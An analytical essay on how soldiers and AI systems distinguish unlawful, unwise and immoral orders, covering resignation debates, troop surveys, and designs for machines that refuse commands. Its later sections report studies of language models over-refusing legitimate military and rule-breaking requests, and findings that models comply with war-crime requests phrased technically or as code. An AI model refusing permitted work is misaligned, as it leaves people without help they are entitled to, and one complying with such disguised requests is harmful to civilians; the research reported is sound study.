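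*The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States* (Kohn, 2002) describes an episode that makes it clearer why hints are included. When President Clinton announced that he would let gay people serve openly, the Joint Chiefs of Staff floated rumours that they and dozens of other officers would resign. They encouraged retired officers to stir up opposition, then more or less openly negotiated a compromise with the President. Joyner remembers the same chiefs as hostile but obedient. On Kohn's account, they did not disobey an order because they got it changed first, and nobody had to resign.

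Kohn also expects resignations to change who gets promoted. If one prominent general quit over a policy, presidents would start asking candidates about their politics and morals to find out whether they might quit too. Senior commands would become political appointments, and presidents would be less frank with their generals. He adds that an officer who leaves in wartime abandons his troops and encourages the enemy.

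Kohn is less convincing when he says that officers who resign on moral grounds impose their morality on the country. An officer who leaves without changing the policy hasn't imposed anything, so the charge fits only a resignation that changes the policy or was meant to. Kohn accepts that, very rarely, an officer who believes he has become ineffective may ask to go and leave quietly. His examples are General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff who retired in 1997, and Admiral William Fallon, who gave up Central Command in 2008.

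Critics answer that advice sometimes fails, and that an officer then needs another way to prevent a serious wrong. *Exit as Voice* argues that if any protest could resonate, it would be one by generals and admirals, some of whom should be willing to resign publicly. In *Officer Resignation and the Space Between Theory and Practice*, Menchaca-Bagnulo (2019) defends conscientious resignation in times of extreme duress as part of an officer's duty to conscience and country. In *Resign in Protest?*, Feaver (2017) argues that advocates of resignation understate its drawbacks and exaggerate its benefits.

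There isn't much evidence about the benefits of resigning in protest, because so few senior American officers have done it. No chairman of the Joint Chiefs has resigned, and only one service chief has stepped down in protest in many decades, according to The Hill's *When should a secretary of defense or senior general quit?* The column's claim that Mark Esper's resignation as defense secretary would have had no effect on President Trump is plausible, but it is a guess.

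Dubik proposes quiet resignation as a way to avoid the political damage. Golby doubts that anyone could keep a wartime resignation quiet, since staff would leak and the President's opponents in Congress would ask questions. General Johnson allegedly planned to hold a press conference. Golby also thinks that Dubik's standard of wasted lives is too loose, because any civilian leader who gives the military less than it asks for wastes lives to some degree.

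Even if an officer could leave in silence, he would give up most of his influence. A quiet departure puts no pressure on anyone, so it respects civilian control but rarely stops the policy. A public departure might stop it, but through the kind of pressure that Kohn objects to.

Many veterans seem to accept that pressure. Golby reports that the share who agreed that a senior officer should resign in protest over an "unwise" order rose from 27% in 1999 to 59% in 2014. Katz gives almost the same figures for an "immoral" order, 26% and 63%. If veterans' answers reflect what serving officers think, teaching officers to distinguish the two kinds of order has had little influence on their views about resignation.

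### Widmar's guidance

In November 2025, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saw the lawmakers' video about illegal orders. He asked his legal adviser, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, how a commander should decide whether an order is lawful and what to do if it isn't. *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire*, by Bertrand and Cohen of CNN, relies on unnamed sources for his answer. The Joint Staff declined to comment.

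According to the sources, Widmar said that a commander who is unsure whether an order is legal should consult a legal adviser and, if he concludes that it is illegal, consider asking to retire. Widmar advised against resigning in protest, which people could see as political, or picking a fight to get fired. He reportedly didn't mention any duty to disobey. His advice was meant to help Caine in conversations with senior officers, and nothing in the report suggests that Widmar sent it to the troops.

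For officers who are able to retire, this advice changes the response to an unlawful order from refusing to leaving. Widmar reportedly described an unlawful order as one that is "patently illegal", which is the kind that soldiers must refuse. The advice would be easier to defend if it were meant for doubtful orders, where a commander takes a large risk by refusing and may regret obeying. Retirement is a sensible way out of that position.

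Golby offers a better defence of resigning when he says that even Kohn and Feaver, who oppose resigning over policy, think an officer has a duty either to resign or to disobey when the order is illegal. An officer who leaves in time avoids committing the crime, but someone else may commit it. If the crew retired rather than fire on the market, and the commander found another crew, the civilians would still die. Maurer told CNN that a service member who is confident an order is unlawful, and has failed to talk the superior out of it, should disobey and report it through the chain of command. Reporting gives someone else a chance to stop the strike.

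Retirement is also slow. A commander who receives an unlawful order to be carried out tonight can ask to retire, but he still has to decide tonight whether to pass the order on. If he refuses, he has done his duty, and asking to retire adds little. If he passes it on while waiting to retire, he may be guilty of a crime.

Widmar reportedly gave Caine a second piece of advice that could matter more. He said that only the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can decide whether the President's orders are lawful, because an executive order of February 2025 makes the legal opinions of the President and the attorney general binding on the whole executive branch. The office had already approved the boat strikes that September. Once the office had cleared a presidential order, a commander who accepted this advice could treat the order as wrong but not as unlawful, however bad he thought the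 legal reasoning was. The taught response to a lawful but wrong order already includes leaving. The Justice Department later withdrew the interrogation memoranda, which is a reason for caution about relying on the office's opinions.

Retiring doesn't free an officer to speak, either, because he remains subject to military law, as Hegseth's pursuit of Kelly shows.

Some of the same advice makes more sense for disagreements over policy. Feaver and Heidi Urben, a former Army intelligence officer, wrote in September 2025 that "quiet quitting" lets officers with professional objections leave without challenging civilian control. They also wanted officers to speak up when the profession's values are at risk, and to be willing to be fired for it. If a secretary fires an officer, Congress can at least question him about the decision. That same month, Hegseth told hundreds of generals and admirals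 to "do the honorable thing and resign" if they disagreed with his vision. If everyone who disagreed resigned, he would have the politically selected high command that Kohn feared, without having to question any candidates.

### The Southern Command retirement

Admiral Alvin Holsey ran Southern Command, which oversaw the boat strikes. In October 2025, when Holsey had been in the job for less than a year, Hegseth announced that he would retire. Holsey handed over to his deputy on 12 December. The public evidence doesn't establish that he left rather than carry out an unlawful order, though people who oppose the strikes may be inclined to see it that way.

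CNN's *Commander in charge of US military operations in the Caribbean retires* reports that Hegseth thought Holsey wasn't moving aggressively enough against traffickers, and that officials at Southern Command were worried about the legality of the strikes. This doesn't show that Holsey shared their worry. Holsey and Hegseth met at the Pentagon on 6 October. According to CNN reporting relayed in The New York Sun's *Commander of American Forces in Latin America Steps Down*, Holsey offered to resign at the meeting, but they put the idea aside for the time being.

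Other accounts make Holsey's departure sound more like a dismissal. Five sources told Phil Stewart of Reuters that Hegseth had pushed Holsey out. A Pentagon official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon asked admiral in charge of boat strikes operation to retire* said that Holsey "was not fired, he was asked to retire on good terms". Holsey gave no public explanation, but Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that Holsey told senior lawmakers his reason was private and unrelated to the operations in his command.

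These accounts are partly compatible. A commander might offer to leave after a quarrel, stay for a few days, and then hear that his boss still wanted to accept the offer. The best-supported conclusion is that Hegseth wanted Holsey to leave. It is not known whether Holsey objected to the strikes on legal grounds, or whether he would have stayed if Hegseth had let him.

His departure didn't end the strikes. They had killed at least 87 people by the day of the handover (Associated Press, 2025) and more than 100 about a week later (Dawn, *Donovan named as new head of US forces in Latin America*, 2025). The two counts come from different outlets, so the difference between them is only approximate. In August 2026, Southern Command replaced the operation with a new task force against criminal networks (Oliverio, *SOUTHCOM replaces Southern Spear with Western Hemisphere task force targeting criminal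 networks*, 2026).

Golby had predicted that a quiet resignation would leak. News of Holsey's quarrel leaked, but no agreed reason for his departure emerged. His exit is even harder to interpret because so many other officers have left. Associated Press' *Top Army general who was last US soldier to leave Afghanistan* (2026) counts nearly two dozom top military leaders who retired or left their jobs early under Hegseth. Widmar joined them in July 2026, almost a year before his term ended. He told Raquel Rutledge of ProPublica that he was leaving for personal reasons, after two years of living apart from his wife, and there is no public evidence of any other reason. Feaver complained to Rutledge that Congress had let Hegseth reshape the force without demanding a clear explanation.

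## Do people and language models sort orders consistently?

To use the three-part scheme, a soldier must be able to tell which kind of order he has received. The drone crew has to recognize that the market order is a crime, that the courier order is at worst a mistake, and that the house order is lawful even though it seems wrong. Even a crew that knew the right response to each kind of order would sometimes obey or refuse the wrong ones if it misclassified them.

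Social scientists know more about why people obey orders than about how they classify them. *The Social Psychology of Authority* reviews research by Kelman and Hamilton, who used surveys to study how the public reacts to abuses of authority and why people commit "crimes of obedience". But Maurer says that nobody has studied what leads a service member without legal training to conclude that an order is lawful or unlawful. The evidence about soldiers is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from studies in which researchers tell them what kind of order they have received and ask what they would do.

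### Paratroopers and future generals

In the late 1970s, researchers surveyed more than 700 American paratroopers about obedience. Maurer quotes their main finding that the soldiers most committed to the military, such as those with the highest rank and the most satisfaction from it, were the most likely to agree with obeying legal orders, even immoral ones. Their readiness to obey did not extend to definitely illegal orders, such as orders to take part in war crimes.

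These soldiers had apparently absorbed the traditionalist view that whether to obey an order depends only on whether it is legal. That is some evidence that people can keep "illegal" and "immoral" apart when orders are already labelled, but it doesn't show that they could have labelled the orders themselves. A paratrooper who says he would refuse a definite war crime may still fail to recognise one. The finding is also a comparison between more and less committed soldiers, so it doesn't show how many would have obeyed an immoral order.

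Forty years later, rising American officers gave quite different answers. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* reports an anonymous survey of 221 officers at three of the five US war colleges between August 2020 and May 2021. They were lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents, with about 20 years of service, and roughly 74% were in the Army. Just over 87% thought a senior officer could disobey a civilian's lawful but "immoral or unwise" order and still be loyal to a higher good.

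The phrase "immoral or unwise" merges two of the three categories, but the figure seems to come from a question about immoral orders only. That question began with a quotation from General Milley on "disciplined disobedience", and officers were then asked whether a similar argument applied to immoral orders from civilians. Milley meant choosing a better means to a superior's end, as at Hill 102. Cohn and colleagues deny that this reasoning carries over to a president's policies, but the wording encouraged officers to assume that it does, so the 87% is probably higher than a neutral question would have produced.

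The officers also imagined themselves as senior advisers whose advice civilians had rejected, and said how likely they would be to resign over various decisions.

| The decision | Officers likely or very likely to resign |
|---|---|
| Position the military to support one faction of Americans during civil unrest | 55% |
| Target the families of suspected terrorists in war zones | 52% |
| Intern all citizens originally from "high-threat countries" | 43% |
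| Help foreign forces use interrogation techniques that resemble torture | 39% |
| Fight an unnecessary war with unachievable aims | 36% |

Many others were undecided. For example, another 30% gave an even chance that they would resign over the interrogations.

The author told respondents to assume that every decision was lawful and that their own assessment of it was probably right. This makes sense for a survey about lawful but immoral orders, but it means respondents didn't have to sort the orders themselves. Yet deliberately killing a suspect's family members, if they take no part in the fighting, is a war crime, much like the market order. An officer who thought so could not say he would refuse the order as illegal, because the question only offered degrees of readiness to resign. Some of the 48% who didn't call resignation likely may have been ready to do something stronger than resign.

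The figures also do not separate unwise orders from immoral ones, because most of the decisions were both. The interrogations would produce hardly any useful information, the internment would not reduce the threat, and the war could not achieve its aims. These decisions belong in the fourth row of the table of eight combinations, where the scheme gives two conflicting answers. The questionnaire also included a large-scale version of the house order, in which disproportionate force would probably win a war sooner and save American lives, but would kill hundreds of thousands more civilians. The article gives no figures for that question, though the answers would show much more about how officers treat an order that is immoral but would work.

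Officers were much more willing to say that disobedience could be justified than to choose it themselves. Only about 15% were inclined to disobey an immoral order and then resign publicly or wait to be fired. About 35% supported "slow-rolling" it, and roughly one in five would have taken active steps to undermine it. More than twice as many favoured the quiet delay Milburn condemns as the kind of open refusal he defends. About 53% would have preferred to resign quietly.

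Nearly a third said that nobody had taught them an ethical framework for such orders, which may help explain why their answers varied. All the percentages are uncertain because only 18.4% of the students at the three colleges answered, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to. They also answered during a contested election and a bitter dispute about President Trump's use of the military. Still, the results fit the surveys of veterans that Golby and Katz report, in which calling an order "unwise" rather than "immoral" made little difference to the answers.

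### Knowing the rule and recognising the case

A 2025 poll comes closer to testing whether troops can identify an unlawful order. Carpenter and Santoso (2025), of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 818 active-duty service members between 13 and 30 June and reported the results in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*. Only 9% said they would "obey any order". Another 9% didn't know, and 2% had no comment.

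The remaining 80% are presumably the source of the headline. UMass Amherst (2025) describes them as understanding their moral and legal duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law. This is generous, because someone who won't promise to obey every imaginable order has accepted that obedience has a limit but may have no clear idea of where it is.

A large majority of the troops accepted the general rule, but only between a third and a half said they would disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. These are the clearest examples of orders the rule covers, and they closely resemble the market order.

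Their answers about the same imaginary order also depended on which question came first. When Carpenter and Santoso asked about the nuclear bomb first, 69% said they would drop it. When respondents first had to think and write about the duty to disobey unlawful orders, the figure fell to 56%. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law similarly raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

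There are at least two explanations. Some troops may not have realised that the order was unlawful until someone raised the subject. Others may have known but expected to obey anyway, because soldiers learn to obey and can go to prison for refusing, until the earlier questions gave them a little courage. Asking soldiers only whether they would obey can't distinguish the two explanations. A researcher would also have to ask each soldier whether the order is lawful. Training soldiers in more law helps the first group much more than the second.

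Either way, the effect suggests that a brief prompt can change answers, which is encouraging for instructors but also means that the categories may not be stable. If writing a few sentences about unlawful orders changes what 13 in every 100 troops say about bombing a city, it would probably change their answers about the house order at least as easily.

Some respondents said they would disobey by confronting their superiors. Others said they would ask questions, create diversions, go absent without leave or become "violently ill". These indirect methods would keep them from committing the crime, but their commander might never learn that they thought the order was criminal. Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases and found that refusal is most effective when it is open. Even an indirect refusal can make it easier for others to refuse.

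In an experiment reported in *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, Oberfield (2026) asked American service members how they would respond to a president who acted against democracy. Some remained committed to following orders, while others were open to disobeying. A bipartisan message from Congress in defence of democracy made respondents more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but a similar message from military leaders had no effect.

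This is awkward for writers who expect the military profession to guide its own members. Braver's rule depends on officers knowing what their profession thinks, and in 2020 Milley sent the whole force a memo to remind them of it. Oberfield gives some reason to doubt that such reminders work. The result for Congress is easier to defend as good reasoning, because Congress makes federal law, and a soldier who is unsure whether an order is legal can reasonably treat agreement between the parties there as evidence. The six lawmakers who made the 2025 video couldn't show such agreement because they were all Democrats.

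### When something wrong also seems illegal

Carpenter and Santoso also asked troops to describe unlawful orders in their own words. About a quarter wrote of a duty to disobey orders that were "obviously wrong", "obviously criminal" or "obviously unconstitutional". Another 8% wrote about immoral orders, although the question was about unlawful ones. One respondent wrote that orders to target non-combatants are "not just illegal — they're immoral".

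He was right, and the confusion does no harm for the orders that most respondents had in mind. The most common example was harming civilians, which 26% mentioned without prompting, and someone who refuses to massacre civilians because it is wrong also obeys the law. The moral and legal standards differ in a case like the house order, where a soldier who treats "obviously wrong" as a test of legality will refuse a lawful strike.

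Some respondents separated law from morality in a way that American military teaching doesn't account for. More of them named international law than US law as the standard for an illegal order, and a few expected new American laws to permit things that would still be illegal. One soldier wrote, "We are not required to obey such laws." That argument would be hard to win in an American court-martial, but he was using "unlawful" for a standard he ranked above his own country's law, as the judges at Nuremberg did, rather than simply confusing unlawful with immoral.

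Psychologists have tested more directly whether moral opinions influence legal ones, though with civilians. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments on about 2,500 people, including nearly 300 law students. Participants read about someone who might have broken a written rule or law and decided whether he had. The researchers varied morally relevant details, such as whether the rule had a good purpose and what the person knew. These details changed participants' verdicts and led them away from the rule's literal wording. The effect was stronger when participants had to answer quickly and weaker when they had to wait first.

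Some of this is legitimate, because lawyers also read rules in light of their purpose. But the results suggest that a drone crew with two minutes to decide about the house order would be more likely to call it illegal than the same crew with an hour. They also support the worry that the Israeli black flag test, which relies partly on revulsion, can lead soldiers to treat horrible but lawful orders as unlawful. Participants in the experiments had no superior waiting for an answer, so the size of the effect on soldiers is unknown.

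The evidence doesn't suggest that language models do better than people, even though they feel no revulsion or hurry. *Exploring the Psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2024) repeated eight psychological experiments on moral and legal judgement with four language models. How closely the models matched human answers varied by experiment. GPT-4 came closest overall, but the models tended to exaggerate effects that were present in people. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But a model trained on human writing can still pick up the human habit of mixing legal and moral questions, so models need to be tested for it.

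### Models and requests for war crimes

Most tests of language models in this area measure whether a model refuses a request. They rarely require the model to say what, if anything, is wrong with the request.

For *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight leading models 322 prompts asking for violations of the law of war. Most of the models refused, but some explained their refusals much better than others. A standard safety instruction improved most models' explanations. The models were more likely to comply when a prompt used technical language or asked for computer code.

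This is roughly the market order, and it is good that most models refused. But every prompt in the test called for refusal, so a model that refused everything containing the word "war" would also have passed, even though it would be useless to the crew when their orders were lawful. A test of whether a model can tell the market order from the courier order has to include both.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites a comparison of 32 leading models by Cui and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.89 between how safe a model was and how often it refused harmless requests. A shopkeeper who asks how shoplifters operate, so that he can stop them, uses many of the same words as a shoplifter. Soldiers' ordinary questions also share many words with harmful requests, because they concern explosives, ambushes and killing people.

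### Legitimate military questions

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured how often models refuse such questions. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells language models to the military, so it benefits if general-purpose models look unsuitable. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 queries without AI help. They tried to write realistic, common queries that a model might treat as unsafe. All the queries were meant to be legitimate, so every refusal counts as false.

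The table gives results for nine of the 31 public models. A deflection is a vague answer or a change of subject. Any remaining responses were blank or cited a lack of information.

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 3.0% | 54.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
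| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 0.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 21.3% | 69.7% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT 5 Nano | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.3% |

Even the public model that answered the most queries failed to answer a third of them, and several answered almost none. The veterans chose queries that were likely to cause refusals, so these figures don't estimate how often a soldier would meet one in a normal week. They also cover only models available by early 2026, and companies change this behaviour between releases. But the spread is very large, given that every query had the same correct response. If the refusals were all responses to some real fault in the requests, the models should have refused much more similar sets of queries.

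The two rows for Grok 4.1 Fast show that it answered 58.1% of the queries when it replied at once and 16.6% when it reasoned first. In the experiments of Flanagan and colleagues, time to reflect made people follow the wording of the rule more closely. Here, reasoning went with many more refusals of legitimate queries. One model can't establish a general pattern, and the cause isn't clear, but the same system can give very different verdicts on the same queries depending on a setting that the soldier may not know about.

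Wording also seems to affect whether models answer. FitzGerald and colleagues had three language models write 1,500 more queries modelled on the veterans' originals. GPT 4.1 answered 12.5% of the originals and 47.3% of the imitations, while Cohere's Command R+ answered 17.5% and 69.3%. The imitations also differ in substance, so models may have answered more of them because they are milder. Models that refused more of the originals also tended to refuse more of the imitations, with correlations above 0.9, so the imitations are still useful for ranking models, though they understate how often models refuse.

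The scoring probably overstates how often the models gave useful answers. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and a second language model judged only the responses that contained one. A bland, useless response without such a phrase would therefore count as an answer. Three different judging models agreed with each other at least 98.6% of the time, but they could have made the same mistakes, and the researchers hadn't yet checked the judgements against human ones.

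One of EdgeRunner's own products, a 20-billion-parameter military model built on an open model from OpenAI, answered only 3.0% of the queries, the same share as the OpenAI model. Training a model on military material evidently doesn't teach it which military requests are legitimate. The researchers also reduced refusals in the EdgeRunner model, and they want military models never to refuse.

One benchmark is based on the principle that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate query. It doesn't require the model to recognise an illegitimate one, so a model that would also help plan a strike on a market could score 100%. The test by Mavi and colleagues has the opposite gap, since it doesn't require a model to answer legitimate queries. A model would have to do well on both before anyone could conclude that it was distinguishing lawful requests from unlawful ones, and even then the results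 wouldn't show whether it could tell an unwise order from an immoral one.

### Helping someone break a bad rule

Pattison and colleagues studied a kind of refusal that neither test covers. They asked whether models can tell a rule that deserves obedience from one that doesn't, using requests for help in breaking rules such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. A model that refuses such a request has read it correctly, but the researchers think it has made a moral mistake by treating every rule as equally binding. They call this *blind refusal*.

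They sorted the reasons for breaking a rule into four families. The body that made the rule may lack the authority to make it. The rule's content may be indefensible, arbitrary or obsolete. A sound rule may be applied unfairly, for instance retroactively. Or the rule may be good and properly applied, but the person has a compelling reason to break it, such as a conscientious objection. A fifth group, the control, contains cases where the rule is just and a model should refuse to help anyone evade it.

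This is the closest match in research on models to the three kinds of order. A rule from someone without authority resembles one kind of unlawful order, an arbitrary or obsolete rule resembles an unwise order, and an indefensible rule resembles an immoral one. The researchers also recorded whether breaking each rule would be legal, so they could in principle use their cases to test whether models separate illegality from injustice.

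They combined these reasons with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords, and had a language model write 1,290 cases. Automated checks removed any case in which a reasonable person might have defended the rule, or in which the user's method, such as forgery, gave the model a separate reason to refuse. They then sent the cases to 18 model configurations from seven families, including GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. GPT 5.4 also judged the responses, without knowing which system had written each one. It recorded whether each response helped the user and whether it recognised what was wrong with the rule.

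The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests to break a bad rule, even when the request raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reason the rule didn't deserve obedience. But a model could explain that a rule was unjust and still decline to help the person affected.

Work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited by Pattison and colleagues, suggests how this can happen. It found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If so, a better judgement about a rule won't necessarily produce a better response. The troops in the 2025 poll showed a similar gap between judgement and action, since far more of them accepted the duty to disobey than said they would act on it. But many troops said they would take part in something plainly unlawful, whereas the models refused to help with something that was often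 harmless.

The 75.4% figure may not apply to the military, because military command was the authority in only 47 of the 1,290 cases. The rest involved rules made by other authorities, such as governments, employers, schools and landlords. A language model also wrote the cases, which people reviewed, and another model scored the answers. The researchers gave the tested models no instructions about their role, whereas a company or an army normally would.

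A more serious problem with using the figure to criticise a military model is that the researchers wrote requests for help evading a rule, and excluded requests for help with a complaint or finding a lawyer. They had a good reason, since a model could otherwise have avoided the hard question. But suppose the sensor operator asks a model how to fake a camera fault so that nobody can carry out the house order. A model that declined and told her to object to the commander or ask to be excused would be giving the response that instructors teach, yet under the standard of blind refusal its answer could count as another failure to help.

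Whether it is a failure depends on whether Kohn or his critics are right. Kohn would want the model to decline, since the order is lawful. Milburn would let the operator disobey some lawful orders, but he would object to the fake fault because it hides the disobedience from the commander. Quiet evasion may be a reasonable response to a landlord's discriminatory rule, but almost nobody in the debate defends it inside a chain of command.

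### The same order with one fact changed

No published test appears to measure whether a model can correctly classify an order as unlawful, unwise, or immoral but lawful. The existing tests use different requests for different purposes. If a model refused the market order, the refusal alone would not show whether the model had recognised a war crime or had reacted to the words "civilians" and "missile".

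One way to test whether people or models sort orders consistently is to change a single fact and see which judgement changes. An order to strike a shell depot beside the home of a family of four becomes unlawful if the enemy has emptied and abandoned the depot, because the strike no longer has military value. If the shells are still there but will be easier to destroy tomorrow, with no difference to the family, the order is only unwise. There is reason to doubt that a model would distinguish these cases reliably, since Pattison and colleagues cite a study by Sun and colleagues (2025) in which commercial models failed to follow changes of context that people recognised.

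A variation on the house order can test whether a model distinguishes unlawful orders from immoral ones. In the variation, the two people asleep near the commander are adult civilians instead of children. Most people would find this strike less terrible, but as lawyers usually apply the rule of proportionality, two adult civilians count the same as two children. The change may therefore affect a model's answer about whether the strike is right, but it should not affect its answer about whether the strike is lawful. If a model calls the strike lawful with the adults and unlawful with the children, its moral judgement has influenced its legal one.

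Some categories would be harder to score than others. Military lawyers could agree on the answers to many questions of legality, and officers could at least say which plans had a reasonable chance of working. But an immoral order is one that the recipient judges to be seriously wrong, and people who fully understand the house order disagree about it. For that category, a researcher could reword the order or change the sequence of questions to check whether a model's answer stays the same, but couldn't mark the answer right or wrong. The same pairs of orders would work just as well for testing soldiers, and would begin to answer the question that Maurer says nobody has studied.

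## How could a military AI respond differently to each kind of order?

Even if a model could reliably tell the market order from the courier order, someone would still have to decide how it should respond to each. The options depend on what the model is connected to, and three arrangements matter most for armies.

A *weapon* might receive target commands directly, so that the commander tells the drone, rather than a crew, to strike the courier. A *decision-support model* sifts surveillance and suggests targets or plans for people to act on. An *agent* carries out staff tasks on a computer, such as booking transport, updating a target database or sending orders to units.

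| Response | Weapon | Decision-support model | Staff agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | Fires at the target | Produces the plan | Completes the task |
| Warn | Displays the problem, and fires unless someone cancels | Produces the plan with the problem stated at the top | Completes the task and reports the problem |
| Ask | Holds fire until someone answers | Requests a missing fact before finishing the plan | Pauses before any step it can't undo |
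| Refuse | Doesn't fire | Produces no plan | Stops and leaves the task to a person |

A refusal has the most effect when the AI is in the weapon itself, because there may be nothing else to stop the attack. If a decision-support model refuses to plan the market strike, the officers can still plan it themselves.

With decision support, the greater danger is that people trust the model too much. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, cite reporting from Gaza that systems built to generate large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm. They want people to keep the authority to question or override a recommendation. They say developers rarely build in safeguards for proportionality, and they doubt that such safeguards are technically possible. Warnings could make over-reliance worse if officers treat the absence of a warning as legal approval.

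A system can also move from one column to another. Assaad and Dorsey point out that the American military system Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and that its operators later used it for targeting.

The problem is different for staff agents because an unlawful order can reach them in pieces. Suppose one agent compiles a list of a suspect's relatives, another finds their addresses, and a third reserves drone flights over those addresses. None of these tasks is obviously criminal, so an agent could recognise the crime only if it knew what its task was for.

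### Five tests before a robot obeys

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, the roboticists Briggs and Scheutz (2015) describe a robot that can refuse spoken commands and explain why. They list five questions the robot should settle before accepting a command.

1. *Knowledge.* Does it know how to do this?
2. *Capacity.* Is it physically able to?
3. *Priority and timing.* Can it do this right now?
4. *Social role.* Does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
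5. *Permissibility.* Would doing it violate a norm?

The question about social role resembles the legal test of authority. The robot must carry out the ordinary wishes of its supervisors, but only its administrators can set certain goals. A drone built this way could ignore a White House aide who told it to kill the courier, but accept the same order from its commander.

Briggs and Scheutz combine the last two questions in one rule. If *obl* means that the robot is obliged to pursue a goal, and *per* means that it may do something, the rule is:

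obl(robot, goal) and not per(robot, not goal) ⇒ the robot adopts the goal

The robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and nothing permits it to decline. In the demonstration, it may decline only if the action might harm someone, including the robot itself.

In the demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot to walk forward. Its sonar detects no surface ahead, so it declines and explains why. The person repeats the command, and the robot replies that walking would be unsafe. When the person promises to catch it, the robot agrees and walks at the next command. The rule against walking off an edge allows exceptions, and the promise counts as one.

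That is reasonable for a robot on a table, but the published mechanism doesn't check whether the person will keep the promise. A weapon with the same mechanism might decline to fire on the market, then fire after the commander says that everyone there is a fighter.

The safety rule doesn't suit a weapon either, because every strike might harm someone. Grimal and Pollard raise a similar objection to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being. A weapon needs a rule that separates lawful from unlawful killing, and that is much harder to write than a rule about edges.

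The five questions don't cover whether the command is a good idea. The drone has a procedure for killing the courier, is able to carry it out, has nothing more urgent to do, takes orders from this commander and would break no law, so it would fire without mentioning the weapons store.

### Who can override a refusal?

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) covers what happens after a machine refuses. Its design, which is only a proposal, checks in order whether a request is feasible, safe, compatible with legal, ethical and social norms, and efficient. The machine must give a reason for any refusal, and the reason determines whether the user can override it.

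| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task isn't feasible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
| It endangers the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| It is illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user must prove his authority and accept liability. If the machine refused on legal or ethical grounds, the two must also go through a structured dialogue in which the machine cites the norm and the reason for it. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will. They conclude that someone who understands that a norm will be broken, and accepts liability, should be able to have it broken.

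One example is a passenger who tells a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn on an empty street. Letting him take responsibility seems fair, because the most likely consequence is a fine, which he can pay.

Walker-Munro writes in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that under Australian law, a superior officer's order doesn't make an unlawful act lawful. The same is true under American law, so a crew that fired on the market would be guilty even if the commander had offered to take all the blame.

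The override is even weaker when the subordinate is a machine. A commander who orders a massacre is already liable for it, so he takes on nothing new by "accepting liability". And because soldiers have a duty to refuse such an order, a criminal commander needs accomplices to carry it out, but he needs none if he can override the weapon.

Slavkovik and colleagues offer bystanders some protection. The user can't override a refusal that rests on danger to other people, because those people haven't agreed to the risk. This rule would stop the market strike, but also the strike on the courier. To make the weapon usable, an army would have to exempt enemy fighters and some level of expected civilian harm from the safety check. Who counts as a fighter and how much harm is acceptable are legal questions, and the user can override the machine on legal questions.

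An army that wanted its machines to follow the taught responses would have to change the table. Under the revised table, nobody in the chain of command could override a machine's refusal of a manifestly unlawful order, but the commander could dismiss any objection that an order was unwise. The present efficiency check doesn't cover unwise orders, since it concerns only the machine's own schedule and whether another machine is about to do the job.

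For unwise orders, a warning would also be better than a refusal that the commander can override, because a drone that gives a warning still carries out the order if nobody replies. If the courier is thirty seconds from a forest and the commander is busy on another radio, a drone that refused would let the courier escape while it waited for an override.

Running every check on every command would be slow, so Slavkovik and colleagues suggest three ways to choose which commands to examine. Designers can list suspect types of command in advance, set thresholds that trigger the checks, or have the machine examine a random sample and learn which commands tend to cause trouble. The last method is poorly suited to weapons because, if unlawful orders are rare, a random sample will contain few of them.

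### Loyalty within the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view of legal overrides. They argue that in high-stakes settings, such as government, AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They call an agent without that limit an "AI henchman", and they fear that a government staffed by henchmen would carry out unlawful orders more readily than human officials do.

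They want the law to impose duties on the agents themselves and to require developers to build agents that fulfil them. They note that punishing users afterwards is a weak safeguard in government, because immunity often protects officials and the state. This is another reason to distrust an override whose only consequence is liability. In a shorter essay, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that a government should verify that its agents will obey the law even when instructed not to.

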